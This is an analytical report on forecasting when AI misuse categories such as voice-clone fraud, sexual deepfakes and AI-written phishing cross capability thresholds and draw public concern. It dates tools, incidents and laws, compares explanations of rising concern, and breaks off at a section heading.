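# When an AI misuse becomes a public concern: forecasting the capability thresholds

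## Intent, capability and public concern

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to harm someone. A fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her parents for money. A student uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude. A criminal has a chatbot write ten thousand messages that seem to come from a bank. Because these acts differ in method and victim, a forecast has to deal with one *misuse category* at a time. A misuse category is a kind of harmful use with a recognisable method and victim, such as voice-clone fraud. The term "deepfakes", which covers all realistic AI-made pictures, video and sound of real people, is too broad to be one.

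A misuse needs a person who intends it, a tool that can do it and a target on whom it works. Intelligence agencies have long reasoned about the person and the tool. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, follows the habit back to the early Cold War and to a formula that the political scientist J. David Singer published in 1958:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Multiplying intent by capability means that, as the intelligence scholar Richard Betts put it, "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". It also means that where intent is already present and roughly steady, the threat grows in proportion to capability, so a forecaster can mostly set motives aside and track the tools. Current practice still separates intent from capability. The UK Government Security Group's *Sourcing a threat assessment*, guidance for government digital services, recommends a report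 with separate entries for each hostile actor's motivation, intent and capability.

Vandepeer thinks the formula is too simple for threats from anyone other than states, and his doubt also applies to AI misuse. Agencies built the model to judge a few clearly defined governments. A misuse category has thousands of possible perpetrators, most of them unknown, and their intent depends partly on how much effort the misuse takes. A teenager who would never have spent a weekend learning to edit photographs may well spend a minute on an app. So intent and capability are not fully independent, and "steady intent" can only mean that the number of people willing to commit the misuse at a given level of effort stays about the same.

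The formula also leaves out how the target responds. A scammer who perfectly clones a grandson's voice gets no money if the grandmother hangs up and calls her grandson.

Public concern is separate from these three. A fraud can succeed for years while only its victims know about it, and legislators can debate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The usual term is *salience*, meaning how much attention an issue gets from the public, the news media and lawmakers.

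### The intent is older than the tools

In 1888 Le Grange Brown, a New York photographer, was accused of cutting the heads out of his portraits of society women, pasting them onto pictures of naked bodies and selling the results in saloons. A history of such images in The Conversation concludes that the inclination to make them has persisted as the tools have changed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) find a similar continuity over a shorter period in South Korea, where they distinguish four eras of image-based sexual violence between the early internet and the recent deepfake scandals.

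Impersonation by telephone needed no AI either. The Internet Crime Complaint Center's *Telephone Scam Alleging a Relative Is in a Financial or Legal Crisis* (2014), a notice from the FBI's unit for online fraud reports, describes callers who pose as a relative under arrest or in a car accident abroad. They beg the victim not to tell the rest of the family. Sometimes a supposed lawyer or embassy official joins the call, and the victim then gets instructions for wiring the money. Nine years later, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned consumers about the same kind of call, but with a cloned voice that "sounds just like" the grandson. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists cloning as one of several tactics, along with the fake lawyer.

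Mass fraudulent email developed from fraudulent letters. In *A Brief History of the Internet’s Favorite Scam*, Brunton traces the advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays small sums now for a promised share of a fortune later, from nineteenth-century appeals on behalf of a prisoner in Spain to the "Nigerian prince". The scheme relied on sending many letters even before email. In 1998, US postal officials seized 2.3 million of them at one New York airport in three months. Counterfeit postage had kept the cost of each letter low, and email lowered it further. Scammers using internet cafés at 70 cents an hour shared templates on thumb drives, changing the names and adding details from the news.

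These cases show that people wanted to do such things and did them. They are much weaker evidence of how many people wanted to, or of whether that number has changed since.

### How AI makes text, images and voices

Nearly all these tools come from *deep learning*, in which developers supply examples instead of hand-written rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the process. Data pass through layers of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called the model's *weights*. After a very large number of examples, the weights hold patterns general enough to produce new material of the same kind. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, then adapts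 the model to a particular job.

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece and adds one to the text. The user's instructions change these probabilities, so including a few facts about the recipient is enough to produce a message for *spear phishing*, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one person.

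Many image generators begin with random noise and remove it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to a written description. If the user adds photographs of a real person, the same process can put that person's face on another body or in another scene. Voice cloning software reduces a recording to numbers that represent the speaker's pitch, timbre and accent. It then generates speech with those characteristics from typed text or from the user's own voice as they speak.

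In each case, the expensive general training is finished before the user starts. The model has already processed enormous numbers of sentences, faces or speakers, so it needs little material about the victim. The FTC's warning mentions a short audio clip of the kind people post online.

How a developer releases a model matters as much as how well it performs. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can filter requests, keep records, shut out abusers and withdraw the service. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model once it is out, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that it runs where nobody is monitoring. Forecasters can therefore largely expect its abilities to remain available, because downloaded copies stay in circulation. Abilities also spread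 by *distillation*, the training of a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation shortens the time before cheaper models can do much the same as the best ones, though it does not advance the best models themselves.

### Four points that a misuse category can pass

*Realism* is how hard it is for people to tell AI output from the real thing under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because a cloned voice that sounds wrong through headphones may convince someone over a bad telephone line if she has just heard that her grandson is in jail. *Accessibility* is how little money, skill, time and source material a person needs to carry out the misuse.

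A technology's quality and the number of people who can use it can change separately. Photography was about fifty years old when George Eastman brought out the Kodak camera in the 1880s. The Kodak was small, cheap and simple, and The Conversation's history describes the boom in secret photography that followed. The camera did not have to take better pictures than a professional's studio camera for this to happen. Quality can also improve without wider access, as when a laboratory or a film studio can make a flawless fake but hardly anyone else can.

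A *capability threshold* is the level of performance or ease of use beyond which a misuse becomes practical for many more people. It may concern realism or accessibility. Harm and salience also have thresholds. A *crossing* is the period in which a misuse category passes any one of these thresholds, and the term means little unless the writer specifies which one.

| Threshold | What is different after the crossing | In voice-clone fraud |
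|---|---|---|
| Realism | People in the relevant situation cannot reliably tell AI output from the real thing | Relatives accept the cloned voice on an ordinary call |
| Accessibility | Many more people have the money, skill, time and material to do it | A caller with no training makes a usable clone from a social media clip |
| Harm | Victims appear at a rate clearly above the earlier one | Families lose money to cloned voices month after month |
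| Salience | The public, news media and lawmakers pay sustained attention | Newspapers cover the fraud regularly and legislators hold hearings |

Crossing a capability threshold takes time because the change seldom happens everywhere at once. For example, language models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so they may cross a phishing threshold in English well before they cross it in one of those languages.

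Realism is not always the threshold that matters. Bengio and colleagues note that child sexual abuse material does damage even when everyone knows that a machine made it. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley argues that an absurd story can serve a fraudster better than a plausible one because only the most gullible people answer it. Each reply takes effort to pursue, and that effort is wasted on people who never pay. If Herley is right, more convincing prose is of limited use to this kind of fraudster. Software that handled the long correspondence for almost nothing would help him more, because he could then pursue the doubtful cases too. The threshold to watch would be how cheaply software can handle that correspondence.

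There is also no level of performance at which every misuse becomes attractive, because offenders can keep using the methods they already have. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that offenders have taken up AI most where it gives them a large advantage over older techniques. It gave them such an advantage in financial fraud, but less of one in spreading false stories, since a genuine picture with a misleading caption was easy to produce and still worked well.

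The salience of a misuse can also fail to match its harm, sometimes for decades. In 1912 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill against fraudulent photographs in response to a trade in fake souvenir pictures of tourists beside President Taft. A fugitive had reportedly used one to win his victims' trust. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* recounts that by then Chicago police had arrested a gang for selling fake nudes of society women, and another gang had used indecent trick photographs for blackmail. The bill's defenders mentioned neither case, and the bill died in the Senate. Early coverage of deepfakes was similar. The first targets were women whose faces appeared in pornography without their consent, but Vice complained that major news outlets had moved too quickly from sex and consent to "fake news". A count of articles about deepfakes would have shown a sharp rise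 in salience, but much of that coverage concerned a different misuse from the one that had victims.

### Why the order and the spacing matter

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Those who act early may adopt measures that do not work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. How bad the dilemma is for a given misuse depends on which threshold comes first and how long the others take to follow.

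In a hypothetical case, a tool passes the realism threshold in month 0 and the accessibility threshold in month 18. Harm rises sharply in month 24, and salience does so in month 30. Someone who tracks realism has 24 months' notice of the harm, someone who tracks accessibility has six, and someone who relies on the newspapers learns of it six months late. A bank that needs a year to change how it verifies callers would therefore have to track realism to act in time. However, realism is also the signal most likely to raise a false alarm, because offenders may still run into many obstacles over the next two years.

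Now suppose a developer releases an equally good open-weight model in month 2, and harm again follows accessibility by six months. The output is no more realistic than before, but the same realism signal now gives eight months' notice, which is too little for the bank. A forecaster who applied the 24-month gap from an earlier case would be badly wrong.

Alarm may also come before any harm, in which case press attention may be an early warning or a false alarm. Harm can begin earlier than the first recorded cases suggest, because victims of fraud and sexual abuse often stay silent out of shame. The date that matters also depends on who is using the forecast. A fraud department needs to know when losses will begin, while someone who expects new legislation needs to know when the public will become concerned. The forecast "Voice cloning will become a serious problem next year" could therefore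 be right for one of them and wrong for the other.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim to test is that public concern about a misuse follows capability more than intent. On this view, people already wanted to do harm, and concern rose when the tools became convincing enough, or cheap and easy enough to use.

Several other causes would produce much the same headlines. Intent may have grown as offenders formed new communities and encouraged one another. Concern may depend on the number of victims, whatever tools the offenders used, or on a *focusing event*, a sudden and widely reported incident that puts a problem on the political agenda. General excitement about AI may raise every AI-related concern at once, including concerns about tools that have hardly improved. Or campaigners and politicians may decide when an issue gets attention, and use new capabilities only as examples.

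The 1880s show how hard it can be to separate the capability claim from the focusing-event account. Concern about the misuse of women's photographs rose in the same decade that cheap cameras appeared, as the capability claim would predict. But the 1888 debate, which led to an unsuccessful bill in the US House of Representatives, followed a few notorious incidents, including Brown's pasted heads and the unauthorised use of the First Lady's portrait to sell medicines. Those two incidents fit the focusing-event account better, and neither required a Kodak camera.

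Voice cloning, sexual deepfakes and AI-written phishing come to mind as examples because people became worried about them, and cases chosen that way will tend to support any explanation of worry. It is more informative to look at tools that became good and cheap without causing much alarm, and at tools that caused alarm before they were very useful. A possible example of the latter comes from CSIS. In 2024 the threat that drew the most public attention was AI deception in elections, where false stories still spread well by older means, while fraud and non-consensual sexual imagery were already harming people.

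## Dating past crossings in voice, images and phishing

Whether concern followed capability depends partly on when each of them rose. Five dates make a usable timeline for a misuse category:

1. The first technical demonstration, when someone shows in public that the method works, whatever equipment and skill it takes.
2. The first easy public tool, when a person without training can do it on ordinary equipment for little money.
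3. The first documented misuse, with a victim or an investigation behind it. An advertisement or a warning does not count.
4. The rise in attention, when coverage or official activity goes up and stays up.
5. The first binding rule, meaning a law or regulation with penalties in a stated country.

The date of the easy tool is a reasonable proxy for the accessibility crossing, and the rise in attention is the salience crossing itself. A demonstration normally comes before the realism crossing, because the presenter chooses which samples the audience hears or sees. A single documented victim comes before the harm crossing, which is much harder to date. Bengio and colleagues find that harms from AI-generated content are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence are limited.

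Statutes, case files and announcements from the time are the most reliable sources for dates, because later surveys are often imprecise about them. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots sold to criminals, in the same table row as the 2017 WannaCry outbreak and a 2022 ransomware attack on a Delhi hospital. Both attacks predate the chatbots, and WannaCry spread through a software flaw without generative AI. A timeline based on that row would date the misuse to 2017, six years before the chatbots went on sale.

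An incident also has two dates, the day it happened and the day the public heard of it. The second is the better one for a forecaster to use, because nobody outside the case could have acted on the incident before then.

### Indicators of attention

Forecasters have to infer public attention from news coverage, web searches, polls and proposed legislation, because nobody records it directly.

News counts respond fastest, but they depend heavily on which articles the researcher can find. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, searched an index of online news for English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 921,057 web addresses, of which 178,172 belonged to recognised news outlets. Their software could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of those (17.5%), because the other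 pages had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. Such a sample over-represents free outlets and, if older pages disappear more often, exaggerates how steeply coverage rose.

The outlets' political leanings add a further bias. Among the American outlets in that sample, those on the right wrote most about malicious use of AI, and those on the left about its social, economic and environmental effects. A change in the mix of outlets could therefore look like a change in concern. Incident databases don't offer an independent check either. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos point out in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a companion study of 27 countries, that the main databases take their incidents from the news.

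Dividing the number of matching articles by all the articles published in the same month corrects for growth in the archive. Searching for the method together with the victim, such as "cloned voice" with "grandparent", excludes stories about other kinds of deepfake.

Search data include people who never appear in the press. Google Trends, the usual source, gives searches for a term as a share of all searches and sets the highest point in the chosen period to 100. A large peak in 2024 can thus make a real rise in 2019 barely visible. Search data also don't separate worry about a tool from demand for it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the services behind AI-made intimate images, cites a letter complaining that search engines answered queries such as "undress apps" with direct links to the tools. Many people who search for those words want to use an app, so a rise in such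 searches may be an early sign of harm without indicating public concern.

Pollsters tend to add a question only once its subject is in the news, which leaves no earlier results for comparison. Respondents may also not know the answer. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, 12% of the scams people reported from 2025 involved AI or a deepfake. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, notes that this figure may be too low, because victims do not always realise that the scammer used AI.

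Bills have exact dates and official records, but they are easy to introduce, most die, and sponsors reintroduce the same text. The US law against fake intimate images began as a bill in 2024 and returned in 2025 as S. 146 in the Senate and H.R. 633 in the House, so a simple count would include the same proposal at least three times. Bill counts also miss actions that regulators can take under existing laws.

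A fixed rule removes some of the discretion. One option is the first month in which a category's share of all articles is at least double its average over the previous year, if the next two months also stay above that line. If voice-clone fraud averaged 4 articles in every 100,000, the line would be 8. Where nobody has made such a count, the start of a run of national reports and official warnings gives a date that is probably right to within a few months. The dates for rising attention in the three timelines come from this rougher method.

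### Voice

In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo on stage, a prototype developed with Princeton University. The user selected a clip of speech, typed new words and heard them in the same voice (No Film School, 2016). The system needed 20 minutes of recordings. Its developer, Zeyu Jin, told fxguide that the version shown on stage did not use deep learning, although most observers had assumed it did (*What sorcery is this?*). Less than six months later, the Montreal start-up Lyrebird promised to copy any voice from one minute of audio (The Next Web, *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice*, 2017). The company advertised its system with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Its developers told Scientific American that one minute was enough because software that had already learned several voices could learn another much faster.

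The possibility of misuse was already obvious. In Princeton University's *Technology edits voices like text*, the VoCo researcher Adam Finkelstein compared the problem to the one Photoshop had created for photographs. Choosing November 2016 as the starting date is a judgement, because engineers had built synthetic voices from recordings of real people before then. The VoCo and Lyrebird demonstrations brought the idea to a wide public.

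The first widely reported voice-cloning fraud became public in August 2019. A caller who sounded like a German chief executive persuaded a manager at a UK energy subsidiary to make an urgent payment to a supplier, and the company lost about $243,000. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI, but nobody published an analysis of the call, so even this date is somewhat uncertain. Erukude and colleagues list a larger case from 2020, in which a cloned voice and forged emails led a bank manager to authorise 17 transfers worth $35 million. Both frauds targeted businesses, where a single success could bring in enough money to justify a lot of preparation.

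By 2019 free code for cloning voices was available, but most people could not install and run it. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model that imitated a speaker from a three-second sample. Microsoft did not release the model, so it counts as a demonstration. In the same month the start-up ElevenLabs opened a website where users could upload a recording, type a script and download the resulting speech. January 2023 is therefore the better date for the accessibility crossing, though a forecaster interested only in skilled offenders would choose 2019.

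Attention rose within weeks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, later cited press reports on faked calls from relatives, the earliest of which was a Washington Post story of 5 March 2023. CNN and Time followed in April and ABC in July. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also published a warning about cloned voices in March.

The best-known incident came almost a year later. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024. The acquaintance, whom Kramer described as a street magician, used ElevenLabs' software to generate the audio in President Biden's voice and sent back two versions at 10:13, for $150. On Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters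 in the state. The voice told them to save their vote for November, and their phones displayed a number connected with a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, proposed a response on 31 January, according to the law firm Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*. The commission adopted it on 2 February and put it into effect on 8 February, 18 days after the calls. The robocall probably explains the speed of the ruling better than its content. The ruling itself, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), followed an inquiry that the commission had opened on 16 November 2023. Before the calls, the commission had already written that voice cloning appeared to fall under existing law. Twenty-six state attorneys general endorsed that reading on 16 January,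 five days before the robocall, and no commenter opposed it.

The FCC's ruling of February 2024 only confirmed that an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, covers voices made by AI when it restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and a few exempt cases, and must identify themselves. The FCC announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal, but the law firm Wiley objected in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal within these limits. February 2024 is the more useful date for the first binding rule on cloned voices because callers could no longer claim to doubt that the law covered them, though one could argue for 1991.

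The FCC fined Kramer under a 2009 law against false caller ID, so the penalty did not depend on the new ruling. The agency proposed the $6 million fine, its first involving generative AI, in May 2024 (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Political consultant behind fake Biden robocalls faces $6 million fine*) and imposed it in September. The 2009 law applies whatever the caller says, so a human mimic using the same number would also have broken it. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges in June 2025.

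Tennessee later extended its protection of a person's likeness to the voice, effective July 2024. In September 2024 the FCC proposed additional rules for AI-generated calls, but the proposal is not among the five dates because it was not binding.

### Sexual images

With sexual images, the first demonstration to reach the public was already a misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) explains that before AI, a convincing fake took considerable time and practice with programs such as Photoshop. In 2017, users of a Reddit forum called r/deepfakes began to put the faces of celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers. Journalists reported on the forum that December, and it grew to more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit closed it in February 2018. By then the method was public, and similar communities have since moved between 4chan, Telegram, Discord and other platforms, according to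 *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

Early face-swapping software needed many pictures of the victim and hours of computing. DeepNude, an application that appeared in June 2019, needed one photograph of a clothed woman and returned a fake nude in under a minute. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press report, but copies continued to circulate. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that users could retrain on pictures of a particular person. *Video Deepfake Abuse* treats 2022 as the turning point because earlier text-to-image systems required expertise and left obvious flaws. Both dates are defensible. DeepNude was the first easy tool, but it only made fake nudes, with uneven results, while Stable Diffusion and its descendants could produce almost any scene.

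Attention rose twice, first in early 2018, though that coverage soon turned to false news. Sustained attention to private victims began in September 2023, when families in Almendralejo, Spain, discovered that boys had made fake nudes of more than twenty local girls. A similar case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, became national news in the United States that autumn. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such material on 4chan, cites CBS and NBC reports that both describe public outrage.

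The Swift images appeared in the same week as the Biden robocall, so that month's article counts for "deepfake" are nearly useless for either category. Officials also grouped the two cases together. In her statement on the robocall ruling, Rosenworcel mentioned a "vile video featuring Taylor Swift".

Public concern rose in South Korea in August 2024, when journalists and students exposed Telegram groups, many of them organised by school or university, whose members exchanged fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and relatives. One channel that turned submitted photographs into nudes reportedly had about 220,000 members. Police had recorded 297 sexual deepfake cases in the first seven months of the year, compared with 156 in all of 2021. President Yoon Suk Yeol demanded a crackdown on 27 August, and on 26 September the National Assembly made it a crime even to possess or watch such images,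 punishable by up to three years in prison.

That law came a month after the scandal, but South Korea had already outlawed making and spreading sexual deepfakes in June 2020, some 50 months before the public alarm. In the United States, Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in July 2019. The law firm Orrick, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025), counts almost forty states that had some kind of law against online abuse by the time Congress acted. Someone who waited for a federal statute would have missed years of binding rules.

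The Senate passed the federal bill on 13 February 2025 and the House passed it on 28 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). President Trump signed it on 19 May. Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, in circumstances the statute defines, faces up to two years in prison. The maximum is three years if the victim is a minor. Platforms had a year to set up a complaints process and must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

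Congress included a realism threshold in its definition of a digital forgery, which covers an image only if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". The offence therefore excludes crude fakes, though they may humiliate their victims just as much. It also excludes realistic images that their makers never publish or threaten to publish.

Minnesota has since tried to ban the "nudification" tools themselves. In July 2026 xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on X, sued to block the law. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, condemns the apps but thinks the ban is far too broad to survive a First Amendment challenge.

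The federal law was first enforced against individuals. On 7 April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio believes he was the first person convicted under the Act (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He had harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, so much of his conduct predated the law. He later received 15 years, 404 Media reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That sentence also reflects his other crimes, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for the new offence, which carries two or three years.

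Platforms' duties took effect on 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website. The agency had written to 15 companies the week before, including Meta, TikTok and X. By 20 May it had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

### Phishing

Automated tailoring of phishing messages is older than chatbots. At the Black Hat conference in August 2016, John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security company ZeroFOX presented a program that studied a Twitter user's posts and wrote that person a message containing a link. The program wrote the messages without human help, but only people with the skills to build and train it could use this method. OpenAI raised concerns about misuse of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, also before most people could use such a system. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, is a clear choice for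 the first easy-to-use tool because it wrote fluent messages on request, in many languages and for free.

The press had been warning since January 2023 that criminals were likely to use chatbots for phishing, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave the same warning in March. Advertisements for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which promised criminals a chatbot without safeguards, became public in July. They show that sellers expected customers, but not that anyone used the tools to send a phishing message or that any victim lost money.

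The first documented misuse is the least certain date in any of the timelines. A cloned voice or fake nude may show signs of forgery, and the victim knows whose likeness the offender copied. Recipients of a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it. The clearest early evidence came from companies that could see what their users typed. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that state-backed hacking groups had used language models for several tasks, including drafting text that was probably for phishing, but misuse almost certainly began earlier.

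No binding rule specifically on AI-written phishing appears to exist. Fraud is illegal whoever or whatever writes the message, so lawmakers have had less reason to single out AI than they had with sexual images, where older laws often covered only authentic pictures. An FTC rule in force since April 2024 prohibits impersonating businesses and government agencies by any method. In September 2026 the agency asked for comments on changing the rule. Newsroom America summarises the question as whether the way platforms optimise advertisements helps impersonators, so the change would not target AI-written phishing either.

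### The lags

An asterisk marks a date that depends on a judgement.

| | Voice-clone fraud | AI-made sexual images | AI-written phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technical demonstration | Nov 2016* | Dec 2017 | Aug 2016 |
| First easy public tool | Jan 2023* | Jun 2019* | Nov 2022 |
| First documented misuse | Aug 2019 | Dec 2017 | Feb 2024* |
| Rise in attention | Mar 2023* | Sep 2023* | Mar 2023* |
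| First binding US federal rule | Feb 2024* | May 2025 | None found |

Some of the lags depend heavily on which event counts as the first of its kind, so a forecaster who uses one of them should also use the definition behind it. If Stable Diffusion replaces DeepNude as the first easy image tool, the lag between the tool and the rise in attention falls from 51 months to 13. If Virginia's law counts as the first binding rule on sexual images, the rule comes 50 months before the rise in attention instead of 20 months after it.

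Attention came 69 to 79 months after demonstration, but this consistency does not establish a general six-year lag. Attention to voice cloning and to phishing rose in the same month, soon after ChatGPT had made all kinds of AI a news subject, so the two cases are not independent. This also limits what can be inferred from the short lags between tool and attention in those two categories.

A negative number in the table of lags means that the events came in the opposite order.

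| Lag in months | Voice-clone fraud | AI-made sexual images | AI-written phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to easy tool | 74 | 18 | 75 |
| Demonstration to documented misuse | 33 | 0 | 90 |
| Demonstration to rise in attention | 76 | 69 | 79 |
| Easy tool to rise in attention | 2 | 51 | 4 |
| Documented misuse to rise in attention | 43 | 69 | −11 |
| Rise in attention to federal rule | 11 | 20 | No rule |
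| Demonstration to federal rule | 87 | 89 | No rule |

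## Deciding what moved concern

Several explanations fit the same sequence of dates, so the lags alone do not show why concern rose. To tell the explanations apart, a forecaster needs to find where their predictions differ.

On the capability account, a tool makes news when it lets many more people act on an intent that was already common but mostly hidden. If this is right, concern should rise soon after a tool becomes convincing or easy to use, in every country where people can get it, and last as long as the tool remains available.

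The focusing-event account comes from political science. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics that follow disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes, described focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. The public learns of them at about the same time as officials do, so they are hard to keep off the agenda. John Kingdon explained why only some of them lead to action. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have already worked out, and the political mood. A striking incident can briefly open a "policy window", and someone has to attach a ready solution to the problem before the window closes. On this account, concern jumps within days of an incident, even if the tool behind it is years old, but a law follows quickly only where someone had already drafted one.

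Other theories deal with attention itself. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem exists for some time without much notice, the public discovers it with alarm, and interest then declines as people realise what a solution would cost. In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of *punctuated equilibrium*, governments can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they neglect most problems for years and then respond to one in a burst. Under either theory, a problem that grows steadily can produce a sudden jump in attention, so the jump is not evidence that the problem has suddenly grown.

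The psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied risk perception, argued that the reaction to an accident depends on its *signal value*, meaning what it seems to foretell. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that experts did not have the technology under control. A train crash that kills many people may cause far less concern, because people think they understand trains. Slovic and colleagues later described the *social amplification of risk*, in which journalists, officials and campaigners strengthen or weaken such a signal as they pass it on.

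| Explanation | When concern should rise | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Within months of a better or easier tool, in many countries at once | A long silence after the tool appears |
| Focusing event | Within days of an incident, mainly in the country where it happened | A rise without an incident |
| Attention cycle or punctuated equilibrium | In a sudden jump at no predictable time | Attention that closely tracks the number of victims |
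| Signal value | After anything that seems to foretell a new danger, however little harm it did | Strong concern about a harm that people find familiar |
| General excitement about AI | Whenever AI as a whole is in the news | A rise in one misuse category's share of AI news |

A single incident rarely holds attention for long. Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 online news articles from the weeks around six violent attacks and six natural disasters in the United States. On average, coverage peaked about five days after the event and returned to its usual level after ten. Those events killed or injured people, so their coverage is only a rough guide to how long a voice-cloning fraud would stay in the news. But if coverage of a mass shooting fades so quickly, months of coverage of a misuse category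 need some further cause, such as new incidents. By day 30, "legislation" was among the prominent words in coverage of the attacks, which suggests that the political argument can outlast the initial surge in coverage.

### The case for intent

Intent matters a great deal in law. The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it an offence to publish a fake intimate image of an adult only if the publisher intended or caused harm. For an image of a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish is a crime if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. But McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue that creating a sexual deepfake in itself violates the victim's sexual autonomy, so a private motive such as fantasy should be no excuse.

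Members of the public also consider motive. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 US adults to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. Each person rated three of 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the maker (an intimate partner or a stranger), the content (the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something) and the purpose (harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure). Compared with a video made to cause harm, the odds of a more favourable rating were 7.4 times as high for one made for sexual pleasure and 18.9 times as high for one made for entertainment.

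Odds ratios like these make the change in opinion look larger than it is when nearly everybody objects. If 3 in 100 people would tolerate a video made to hurt them, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that to about 19 in 100, and the other 81 still object. The survey's figures are close to this. Of the sexual scenarios, respondents minded least when a partner made the video for his or her own pleasure, and 82% of those who rated that scenario found it unacceptable. When the maker shared the video, respondents found sexual pleasure no more acceptable as a motive than harm.

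Motive therefore affects how much people blame an offender, but it does not explain why concern rises in a particular year. It could explain the rise only if more people became willing to commit the misuse at the same level of effort.

There is some reason to think this happened with sexual images. Members of the South Korean Telegram groups encouraged one another, and a large group may make the abuse seem normal. Many offenders also don't think of themselves as malicious. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study, cites American research in which people who had shared real intimate images said they did it "for the upvotes" or for fun with a friend. Rebecca Umbach and her colleagues surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about AI-made images. According to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2% admitted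 to some form of the abuse, often describing it as a joke.

But people who do it as a joke are probably the least likely to bother when it takes much effort. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, interviewed ten Australian perpetrators, whose accounts suggested that easy tools and a sense of anonymity had lowered the barriers. Ten people from a survey panel can't represent all offenders, but their accounts are consistent with more people offending because it took less effort. If so, accessibility caused part of the growth in intent. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same question every year about willingness at a fixed level of effort, because a single survey like Umbach's can't show a trend.

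Intent can also change after the images are made. A participant in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) had used an app to make intimate videos with her boyfriend for fun. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. The app and the videos had not changed, so a forecaster who tracked only the app would have missed the misuse.

### Fakes that everyone knows are fake

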